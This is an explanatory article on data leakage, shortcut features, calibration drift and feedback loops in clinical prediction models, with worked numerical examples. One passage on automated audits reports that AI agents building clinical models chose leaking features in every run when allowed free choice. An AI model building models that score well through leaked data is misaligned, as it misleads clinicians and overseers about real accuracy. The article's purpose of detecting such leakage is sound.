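An AUROC close to 1 is a good reason to look for leakage. In *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation*, several standard models of ovarian cancer risk reached an AUROC of 0.9999 or more when they used every numeric feature. The researchers considered this implausible, and under a stricter protocol the AUROC fell to about 0.70. That protocol also limited the models to selected biomarker panels, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

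Developers can also add a leak on purpose to see how it changes their results. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports that the AUROC rose above 0.98 when the researchers kept data recorded after the complications they were predicting.

A leaking model can also have an unremarkable AUROC, like those Epic reported for its first sepsis model. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks affected the area under the precision-recall curve more than the AUROC. On simulated hospital data, removing inputs that were unavailable at admission lowered one model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.45 to 0.27.

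A more direct test is to train a model on a single feature, or a single class of features, that should not be enough to predict the outcome. Ramadan and colleagues exposed the problem with final diagnosis codes by training a model on the codes alone. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, applied the same test to timing. A model that received only the hour of the stay and the number of recent measurements predicted sepsis within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.761. Adding the clinical values raised the AUROC to only 0.779.

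The larger model may still use the clinical values, which overlap with timing, but an AUROC of 0.779 gives the developer little evidence that the model detects more than the routine of care. The test can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of features, such as a normal blood count taken at an unusual hour.

Developers can also retrain a model without a suspect feature and see how far its accuracy falls. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did this to show how much mechanical ventilation had inflated the accuracy of a model that predicted intensive-care admission. But if other features carry the same information, the accuracy may hardly change.

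Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors suspect sepsis in 100 of 1,000 patients. Forty of the 100 develop it, as do 9 of the other 900. The doctors order a lactate test for all 100 suspected patients and a blood culture for 95 of them, including 38 who develop sepsis. They order neither for anyone else. For a single yes-or-no feature,

AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2

The lactate order alone gives an AUROC of (1 + 40/49 − 60/951) / 2 = 0.877, and the blood culture order alone gives 0.858. A model with both orders also reaches 0.877. If a developer deletes the lactate order, the AUROC falls by only 0.019, so the order looks unimportant. Deleting both orders reduces the AUROC to 0.5. Developers should therefore remove all the features that could reflect the same decision, though they may not think of every one.

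*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) gives an extreme example from autism questionnaires. In the toddler data, the label was "yes" whenever the total score on ten questions was above 3. Removing the score doesn't help if the ten answers remain, because a model can add them up. When the researchers also removed the answers, leaving mainly demographic details, the best AUROC across their combined data was 0.766.

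The same problem arises when doctors' orders help define the outcome. Ganatra and colleagues advise researchers to publish the code that defines their labels and to repeat the analysis with definitions that exclude antibiotics.

### Looking inside the model

A developer can read each term in an interpretable model and check whether its direction makes sense. Researchers found the asthma term in the pneumonia model this way. The method works best for surprising patterns. A term that raises the predicted risk of a heart attack when a doctor has ordered a troponin test looks sensible, so a reader may approve it even though it only reflects the doctor's suspicion.

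For models that are too complex to read, developers often use feature-attribution scores. SHAP, a common method, divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the features. For a logistic regression with independent features, the contribution of feature j to the log odds is

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

where βⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is the patient's value and x̄ⱼ is the average value. If an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.2 and 10 percent of patients have one, the order contributes 1.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.08 for a patient who has it.

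Attribution scores don't show why an order was placed. Suppose doctors at one hospital order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, while software at another orders them automatically for certain vital signs. If the two hospitals' records are otherwise identical, the models and their attribution scores will be identical too, even though only the first model repeats a doctor's judgement. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore treat attribution scores as sanity checks, not as causal evidence.

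A ranking of features by importance drew attention to the code for a scratched cornea in Ramadan and colleagues' model for predicting death, but it did not show why the code mattered. Rankings can also hide a shortcut by dividing its importance among several features. If lactate, culture and antibiotic orders all reflect the same clinical suspicion and each receives a third of the importance, none of them may rank near the top.

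Inspection is still useful for clinical notes, where filters based on dates and obvious words miss some shortcuts. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that progress notes often mention discharge plans before the patient leaves. It proposes using interpretability to check a model's inputs before final training, as well as to explain its predictions afterwards.

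### Checking against what clinicians did and knew

Researchers can test whether a model only follows clinicians by lining up each patient's scores around the first relevant order and measuring accuracy hour by hour before and after it. If the scores start to distinguish patients with the illness from those without it only after the order, the model is probably detecting clinicians' response to the illness. Kamran and colleagues used a simpler version of this test to expose the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

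If a doctor records a suspicion in a note before ordering anything, a model that uses the note will seem to recognize the problem before the doctor does. Early scores are also based on less data, so researchers should run the same test on a model that doesn't use clinicians' orders as inputs.

Clinicians can also go through the variables and explain how each one enters the record. Someone who knows the common blood pressure drugs could have spotted the problem in the Maine hypertension model from its feature list. van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings*, recommend involving a local clinician or nurse when the data are extracted. Their example is a note that reads "Hypertension: -", which could mean that the patient doesn't have hypertension or that nobody asked.

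They also suggest asking a clinician to list patients who belong in the study, then checking that the software found them. A local expert may know of changes that don't appear in any patient's record. For example, if a laboratory replaces its thyroid hormone analyser, the normal range might change from 7–16 to 11–21 pmol/L.

Such a review takes a long time for a model with thousands of features. It can also miss faults that arise after data extraction. For example, the zero padding that misled Duke's sepsis model would not have appeared in a list of clinical variables.

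### Silent live running

In silent live running, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the scores from the staff. The model receives only the data that the hospital's systems can supply at that moment, and the scores can't change anyone's treatment. Developers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The Duke team discovered their model's false alarms in a silent run.

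*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used a year-long silent run to study why a model's accuracy falls in live use. The logistic regression model predicted each day whether a patient at the University of Michigan would later test positive for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. It was trained on 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017, using 8,070 yes-or-no features.

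The training data came from a research database, which typically received new entries between a day and a week after staff made them. For the silent run, the team built a faster feed with a delay of less than eight hours. It scored patients from July 2020 to June 2021. The researchers later extracted the same patients' data from the research database, so that they could compare the two sources over the same period:

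| Source of the data | Period | Stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research database | 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database | 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The middle row makes it possible to divide the loss of AUROC into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

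The first part is the effect of changes in patients and care between the two years, which slightly improved the AUROC. The second is the effect of switching from research data to the live feed, which lowered it by 0.016. By contrast, most of the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), came from the change of year.

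These differences are small and uncertain. Only 188 patients in the silent run had the infection, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total loss of AUROC ran from −0.033 to 0.056. The study therefore doesn't establish that data feeds usually matter more than changes in patients, but its method of extracting the live period's data a second time is still useful.

The comparison also helped the team find specific faults. Between the two sources, 77 percent of the features differed at least once, but only 20 percent differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. To see which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live features at a time with the research version. In the first half of the run, replacing the past medication features raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing the current medication features raised it by 0.005, and replacing those for the patient's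 location in the hospital raised it by 0.003.

Some differences came from software that processed location codes inconsistently, which the hospital could fix. Others arose because records change. The flag for an abnormal laboratory result could appear up to a day after the result, and doctors often cancelled or changed drug orders. The team switched from drug orders to records of drugs given, which come later but change less. The live system also failed on 10 days, and long gaps in its scores accounted for most of the 46 stays in which the two sources gave very different risks.

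A silent run can miss a model's dependence on clinicians, because their orders also appear in the live feed. The Michigan label also depended on clinicians, since a patient counted as infected only if a doctor had suspected the infection and sent a stool sample. To find this kind of shortcut, researchers have to combine the silent run with scoring patients before the first order.

### Automated audits

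Bao and colleagues wrote software that gives each feature a 1 if its data were available by the prediction time and a 0 if they were not. A feature calculated from several others gets a 0 if any of them does, so a "risk score" that includes length of stay fails at admission. Features with no documented source also fail. The software still caught a leaking feature after it was renamed, but a filter based on names missed it.

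The audit is designed for AI agents that develop clinical models on their own. When GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash could choose any feature, both chose leaking features in 10 of 10 runs. Neither did so when told to predict at admission. A simple program that added whichever feature most improved accuracy made the same mistake, so the cause was the assigned goal rather than anything peculiar to language models.

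The audit's accuracy depends on its availability labels, which independent clinicians have not yet checked. For example, the audit accepts diagnoses marked as present on admission. If the Chinese hospitals in the study use that flag the way American hospitals do, the audit would accept diagnoses that doctors made days after admission.

Hendel's audits test for a different problem, and developers can run them before training a prediction model. One measures how well a classifier can tell whether two records belong to the same patient. In intensive-care data, a classifier using only the number of recent measurements did this with an AUROC of 0.879, but this fell to 0.685 when it had to distinguish between similar patients. Filling gaps with the last known value made patients easier to recognise. It also seemed to improve sepsis prediction by 0.163 when the same patients appeared in the training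 and test sets, but by only 0.046 when they did not.

*bioLeak* (2026), a package for the programming language R, includes a test that shuffles the labels and retrains the model. If the model is no more accurate with the real labels than with shuffled ones, it has probably learned nothing. But the test can't distinguish shortcuts from patterns caused by disease, because both are real patterns in the data and shuffling destroys both. The package's documentation describes the test as diagnostic, not decisive.

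### What the standards require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. They should define every predictor, "including how and when they were measured", and describe any treatments patients received. They should also explain how to handle inputs that are unavailable when the model is used. A paper could meet the timing requirement for a blood test by giving the time a nurse drew the blood, but not the time the result arrived. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a model with data leakage.

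Reviewers can judge a model's quality with PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) designed to replace a 2019 tool. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. These include whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used, whether staff recorded them without knowing the outcome, and whether the interval between predictors and outcome was appropriate.

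PROBAST+AI also includes a question about whether researchers avoided "data leakage", but it uses the term only for training data that end up in the test data. A model built on final diagnosis codes could pass that question and fail the one about availability. No question directly covers whether a predictor repeats what the clinician already suspects. A sepsis model that uses an earlier antibiotic order could therefore pass the availability question. If its definition of sepsis includes antibiotics, it might still fail the question about whether researchers determined the outcome without using the predictors.

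### How common is leakage?

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 22 reviews that found errors in machine-learning research, affecting a total of 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews covering 648 papers in 30 fields.

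These totals don't show what share of all papers have leaks, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code or data. Most of the errors also differ from the shortcuts in health records. The more common errors involve mixing training and test data, and only 7 of the 41 entries mention features the model should not have had. One of those 7 is the hypertension model.

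Features that should not be in a model may also be harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into eight types, one of which is the use of such features. They do not subdivide this type, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular problem. They ask researchers to justify their features in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions about leakage.

### An order for the tests

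The cheapest tests should come first, particularly those that can prevent a bad model from being trained:

1. Fix the prediction time. Ask a clinician and a database engineer how each variable arises and when a live system could read it, then run an automated availability check.
2. Train small models on timing, orders and codes separately, to see how far each gets without the patient's measurements.
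3. Train the full model. Investigate if its accuracy is nearly perfect or hardly better than that of a small model.
4. Read the model or its attribution scores, and ask clinicians about anything odd. Retrain without whole groups of related features.
5. Measure accuracy before the first clinical action, and compare it with that of a model without clinicians' orders.
6. Run the model silently until enough outcomes have occurred, then extract the same period from the research database and compare. For a rare outcome, even a year may leave wide confidence intervals.

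Reviewers who can't access the data can still check the variable list and ask the researchers for the results of steps 2 and 5.

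## Why do these models fail when clinical practice changes?

A model can pass all of these checks and still fail a year later, because a silent run measures accuracy only under a hospital's current habits, and the model may depend on the habits it learned from. For example, if doctors start ordering a test more freely, an order becomes weaker evidence of illness, but the model still gives it the same weight.

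### When a test becomes routine

Suppose that 5 percent of the patients on a ward deteriorate. Doctors order a certain blood test for 60 percent of the patients who will deteriorate and for 6 percent of the others. If D means that a patient deteriorates, Bayes' rule gives the risk among patients with an order:

P(D | order) = P(order | D) P(D) / [P(order | D) P(D) + P(order | not D) P(not D)]

= (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95) = 0.030 / 0.087 = 34 percent

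The hospital then makes the test nearly routine, so that doctors order it for 90 percent of the patients who will deteriorate and 50 percent of the others:

P(D | order) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.520 = 9 percent

Out of 1,000 patients, 520 now have an order, up from 87. The patients' physiology hasn't changed, and the same 50 deteriorate. But a model trained on the old records still assigns a 34 percent risk to everyone with an order and a 2 percent risk to everyone without one. Its average prediction therefore rises from 5 to 19 percent, nearly four times the true rate.

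Using the test's result instead of the order does not avoid the problem. Suppose the result is high in 80 percent of tested patients who deteriorate and 10 percent of tested patients who don't. Under the old policy, 81 percent of patients with a high result deteriorate. Under the new one, only 43 percent do, because the hospital now tests many more healthy people, some of whom also have high results.

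### Ranking and calibration

A change in practice can damage a model's ranking of patients, its calibration or both. In this example, the AUROC of the order alone falls from 0.77 to 0.70, so the order still ranks patients fairly well even though the predicted risks are far too high. Calibration can also fail while the AUROC stays the same. If doctors ordered the test for 77 percent of the patients who deteriorate and 23 percent of the others, the AUROC would still be 0.77, but only 15 percent of the patients with an order would deteriorate. A hospital would miss this change if it monitored only the AUROC.

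If a model still ranks patients correctly after practice changes, a hospital can use recent patients to re-estimate the risk each score implies. This adjustment can't restore the information lost when doctors start ordering a test for everyone, because the order then no longer distinguishes one patient from another.

Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome concept shift. In the blood test example, the same cause produces both: orders become more common, and each one implies a lower risk. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this clinical presence shift, in which hospitals change what they record and when, while the patients and their outcomes stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that a statistical description of a shift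 can leave its cause unclear. A sudden rise in lactate orders could reflect an outbreak of infection or a new admission policy, and the model should raise its average prediction only if there is an outbreak.

### When doctors learn that a test matters

*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) simulates what happens when testing patterns change after a model has learned from missing values. In one example, a family doctor measures cholesterol mainly in patients who seem to be at risk of heart disease, so a missing value suggests lower risk.

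The simulation created 20,000 people, of whom about 34 percent had the outcome. One predictor was missing for about half of them, mostly people at lower risk. The model was a logistic regression that received the predictor, with gaps filled by 0, and an indicator of whether it was missing. Groenwold then applied the model to 20,000 new people under four patterns of testing:

| Who has the measurement | AUROC | Average error in predicted risk |
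|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of people as before | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| No one | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

When everyone is tested, the model overestimates risk because it learned to associate testing with higher risk from data in which doctors tested mainly higher-risk people. When a random half are tested, the model underestimates risk for untested people and overestimates it for tested people. These errors nearly cancel out on average, so comparing only the average predicted risk with the outcome rate would miss most of the damage to the model's ranking of people by risk.

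Groenwold also tested multiple imputation, which estimates missing values from the other data. Even with a random half of the values missing, the model's AUROC was 0.663, the same as with no missing values, which is suspiciously good. The imputation used the outcome to estimate the missing values, and Groenwold says he handled missing data the same way when applying the model. A doctor using a model does not yet know the outcome, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

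Groenwold calls the problem "the curse of knowing", because doctors who learn that a test predicts the outcome may change whom they test. He thinks this is more likely with a paper score chart, which shows the predictors, than with software that runs in the background. The simulation had only one measured predictor, and a change in who gets a particular test would usually matter less in a model with hundreds of inputs.

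### A new record system in 2008

Hospitals sometimes change many of a model's inputs at once. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied such a change at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC, which replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. The public version of MIMIC-III hides the real dates, so researchers usually mix all the years when they split patients into training and test sets. But Nestor and colleagues obtained the real year of each stay.

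They used 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. From the first 24 hours of data, their models predicted whether a patient would die in intensive care. For each test year, they trained the models on all the earlier years. In one version, the inputs were 181 laboratory and vital-sign items as the hospital's software labelled them. In the other, the researchers had grouped items with the same clinical meaning into 68 categories. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one:

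| Model | 181 separate items | 68 clinical categories |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models failed because the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on the old codes therefore processed every patient after the change as if nobody had measured their heart rate. Grouping each measurement's old and new codes removed most of the loss in performance. It had a similar effect on predictions of a stay longer than three days, reducing the random forest's largest drop in performance from 0.10 to 0.03.

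Testing on randomly mixed years, as is usual, would have hidden much of the problem. With separate items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on mixed years but averaged 0.76 on future years. Most models recovered slowly even when they were retrained on data that included the new codes, though GRU-D began to improve after about two years.

These results show how much a model can depend on the way a hospital labels its data, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of changes in doctors' behaviour, since staff presumably went on measuring heart rates much as before. Grouping codes can't help when doctors start ordering a test for different patients, because the code stays the same while its meaning changes. The smaller losses that remained after grouping could reflect changes in care, in the patients or in both.

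### Calibration drift over years

Slower changes often worsen a model's calibration but leave its ranking of patients intact. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models that Davis and colleagues trained on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003. The models' AUROCs stayed around 0.75 until 2012, but they all increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

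The same article reports a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, British and Irish patients had an average predicted risk of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6 percent, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8 percent. Predicted risk had gone from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual death rate. The death rate probably fell because surgery became safer. The rise in predicted risk could mean that surgeons were operating on sicker patients or that staff were recording existing diseases more fully, and the averages are consistent with either explanation.

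The choice of algorithm may affect how fast calibration drifts. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, compared seven kinds of model on VA admissions and found that random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models. This is consistent with the 2008 results, in which the random forest's ranking worsened most, because the VA models faced gradual change rather than a sudden loss of their inputs.

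Data from a Polish registry suggest why a model can be more stable than its individual predictors. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared intensive-care patients in Silesia across periods from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, 15 of 37 factors had significantly different associations with death in different periods. Yet a model tested on later patients ranked them by risk as well as it had ranked earlier ones, and its only clear fault was that it predicted too many deaths. The researchers attribute the stable ranking to changes in individual factors that partly offset one another. They call this pattern level drift, which a hospital can correct by resetting the baseline risk. In structural drift, the model's weights become wrong and it needs retraining.

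### The pandemic

COVID-19 abruptly changed the patient population and the care patients received. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that a cancer centre had used since January 2019. The model predicts which outpatients will die within 180 days and prompts doctors to consider discussing future care with anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10 percent. Its 159 inputs come from the previous six months of the patient's record.

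Patients then began to see their doctors by video and had fewer blood tests. The share of visits with no recent laboratory tests rose from 17.7 percent before the pandemic to 24.1 percent in the second half of 2020. In that later period, the model's average predicted risk was 1.5 percent at visits without recent tests and 14.0 percent at visits with them. The share of visits it flagged as high-risk fell from 34.7 to 28.2 percent, although overall mortality was similar. Its false negative rate, the share of deaths it failed to flag, rose from 41.0 to 57.5 percent.

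The missing tests probably explain only part of this. If the model flagged almost no one without tests, it had been flagging about 42 percent of visits with them. If another 6.4 visits per 100 then lacked tests, about 2.7 flags would be lost, less than half of the fall of 6.5. The tests could explain more if the patients who missed them were sicker than average or other patients also had fewer tests. A summary of the published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), says more cautiously that reduced testing "may have contributed". It also reports that calibration and overall ranking did not markedly decline, so routine monitoring of the AUROC might have missed the problem.

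*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger system, the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The researchers recalculated the score for more than 5 million veterans a year. Performance hardly changed between the 2016 and 2018 scores. From 2016 to 2020, the AUROC stayed stable, but the positive predictive value among the tenth of patients with the highest scores fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent.

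Kolla and colleagues found that 19 inputs had shifted, including office visits, hospital stays, blood tests and vital signs. But retraining the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift did not reduce it. A simpler explanation is that the outcome rate fell from 3.76 to 2.97 percent. The score always flags a tenth of patients, and this group included about 48 percent of the outcomes in both years. The lower outcome rate alone would therefore have reduced the positive predictive value from 18.3 to 14.5 percent (18.3 × 2.97 / 3.76), which is almost the whole drop.

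The falling outcome rate may itself reflect a change in practice. Hospital admission depends on what patients and doctors decide, and Kolla and colleagues suggest that quarantine measures can reduce admissions. A model that used only physiological inputs would still have predicted too many admissions if equally ill people were staying at home.

Epic's first sepsis model produced many more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But that change in patients can't be the whole explanation, because the total number of alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients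 fell by 35 percent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients.

### Why a model fails at another hospital

Moving a model to another hospital can change the data it receives as much as years of drift. Lasko and colleagues treat the two as the same problem and define a "site" as a location in both time and space. An early example is Homer Warner's 1961 probabilistic model of heart disease, which later failed on outside data. Researchers who tried again with data from three sites blamed differences in how often each symptom accompanied each disease.

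Lasko and colleagues divide the causes into those that researchers can control and those that arise from how hospitals work. The controllable causes include overfitting, data leakage, mismatched definitions and using a model to answer the wrong question, as they say happened in the asthma case.

Mismatched definitions can be hard to spot even when hospitals share a data format. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* found that each of six sites used a different set of codes for the injectable antibiotic vancomycin. The model seemed to pick up a strong signal only from the codes used at the hospital where it was trained.

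The causes that researchers can't easily control include differences in how common a disease's causes are, and local habits in how, when and for whom staff take measurements. Let T be the site, O the recorded observations, and C and E the true causes and effects of the disease in the patient's body. The argument of Lasko and colleagues then amounts to

P(Y | O, T) = Σ P(Y | C, E) · P(C, E | O, T)

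where the sum runs over the possible values of C and E. The first factor describes how the disease behaves and should be the same everywhere. The second describes what a record implies about the patient's body and, like the meaning of an order in the ward example, it depends on local practice. A model trained on O alone mixes the two factors together.

The link between illness and outcome can vary between hospitals. If one hospital sends asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care and another does not, patients with the same illness can have different chances of survival. Separating disease from recording habits would not remove that difference.

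For the same reason, testing a model at one more hospital doesn't show whether it will work elsewhere. In the ward example, suppose a second hospital orders the blood test for 55 percent of patients who deteriorate and 5 percent of the others. Patients who get the test there have a 37 percent risk of deteriorating, so a model that predicts 34 percent looks well calibrated. At a third hospital, where the test is routine, the same model would still predict 34 percent for tested patients, but their true risk would be 9 percent. Lasko and colleagues report that adding a new site's data to the training set can restore accuracy at that site, but accuracy can then fall to nearly random at a third.

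Large losses of accuracy are possible but not typical. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a 2025 review of 84 studies, found that the AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at new hospitals. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, much more variation than chance would produce. The accuracy of the updated Epic sepsis model also varied between health systems, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that uses it to test it locally.

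None of this shows how much of the loss comes from clinicians' habits. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* partly tests this. Its models generally did worse at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data, and adjusting for differences in patients' recorded characteristics barely helped. This could be because the same entry meant different things at different hospitals, or because the patients differed in ways that weren't recorded. Lasko and colleagues believe that local processes cause many failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured the relative importance of the two groups of causes.

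### Do physiological measurements hold up better?

A model that uses only physiological measurements may be less affected by changes in clinicians' habits, but those measurements can drift too. Laboratories change their equipment and reference ranges, new treatments alter what a given result implies, and doctors still choose whom to test.

Data that look physiological may also reflect whether a patient was tested. Two blood tests, albumin and blood urea nitrogen, were among the VA model's inputs that shifted during the pandemic. The model codes them in categories that include "no result", so the shift could mean that fewer veterans had blood tests, rather than that their levels had changed. The model also puts an unknown pulse in the same category as a normal one.

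Pike compared the two kinds of information directly, and found that the number and timing of measurements improved predictions of death in Boston but not at 204 other hospitals. He had trained the models on 7,762 earlier Boston patients, and he tested them on 43,878 patients at the other hospitals. These are the AUROCs:

| Inputs | Later Boston patients | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
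| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends, and number and timing of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

The trends were as useful at the other hospitals as in Boston. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, adding the number and timing of measurements made predictions at the other hospitals slightly worse. According to Pike, one other 2026 study found that such features made models that predict death from sepsis less transferable, and another from that year found that they added little to trends in predicting kidney injury.

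But all three models lost between 0.05 and 0.06 of AUROC when tested at the other hospitals. The model without the number and timing of measurements lost 0.051, and the model with them lost 0.058, so most of the loss must have another cause. The other hospitals' patients may have been harder to rank. Pike also had to leave out ventilation there because the hospitals did not record it in a comparable way.

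The number and timing of measurements were more useful as predictors when the training data came from many hospitals. They improved the multi-hospital models both in Boston and at hospitals outside the training data, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the Boston set. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set produced no clear benefit elsewhere. Pike suggests that variety in measurement practices may matter more than the number of patients, although the two databases also differ in other ways.

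Pike then simulated a change in practice by deleting three-quarters of the measurements at random. Models that used the number and timing of measurements had been more accurate than models that didn't, but after the deletion they were less accurate. When he retrained both on similarly thinned records, the models that used number and timing were more accurate again. The pattern of measurement was still informative, but the original models had been trained on records with more frequent measurements. The retrained models also did worse on complete records, so a hospital that retrained after a temporary drop in testing would have to retrain again once testing returned to normal.

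## What happens when the model itself changes treatment?

A hospital installs a prediction model so that staff will treat some patients differently. If they do, those patients' outcomes and records change, and the hospital later uses the records to check the model or train its replacement. The model can then look worse than it is if staff give more treatment to patients with a bad prognosis, or better than it is if they give less.

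### A useful alert that looks wrong

Suppose that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock. Under usual care, 40 of the 100 would do so, along with 18 of the other 900. The hospital turns on the alerts, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 40 cases:

| | Before alerts | After alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among flagged patients | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Shock among other patients | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
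| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The alerts spared 30 people, but an evaluator who saw only the second column would conclude that the model overstated risk by a factor of four, and the hospital might switch it off. The records can't show whether the evaluator is right, because a patient whom the alert saved looks the same in them as one who was never in danger.

In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success". *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) cites that warning and explains that a model's measured performance decays most when the treatment it prompts works well. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises hospitals to measure how often staff follow a model's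 recommendations. Falling accuracy may mean the model is working if staff follow its recommendations closely.

### A harmful policy that looks right

Doctors sometimes do the opposite and withhold a burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to use a model to predict survival and treat only the patients predicted to live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it.

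These invented numbers show the effect for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast tumours, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises. For a model that only sorts patients into two groups, the reason is visible in the formula. Let q be the share of patients with slow tumours, s and f the survival rates for slow and fast tumours, and m the overall survival rate. Then

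AUROC = 1/2 + q(1 − q)(s − f) / [2m(1 − m)]

The argument runs as follows:

1. The model ranks slow tumours above fast ones, and the hospital's threshold falls between them.
2. Patients with slow tumours get the same treatment as before, so s does not change.
3. Patients with fast tumours lose a treatment that worked, so f falls.
4. The gap s − f widens. The overall survival rate m changes too, but van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this never reverses the result, so the AUROC rises.

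None of these steps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. So a high AUROC on past data, even from other hospitals, doesn't show that the new policy is safe.

The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model adds one yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that the outcome is possible but not certain in both groups. If the treatment never does harm and the hospital reserves it for patients with the better prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall. But the policy is harmful if the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it.

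Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC implies in each situation:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only good-prognosis patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only good-prognosis patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
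| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row of the table and the septic shock example in the last. In a numerical experiment, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects were not extreme. However, real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the researchers recommend using the table only to check afterwards whether a model may have done harm.

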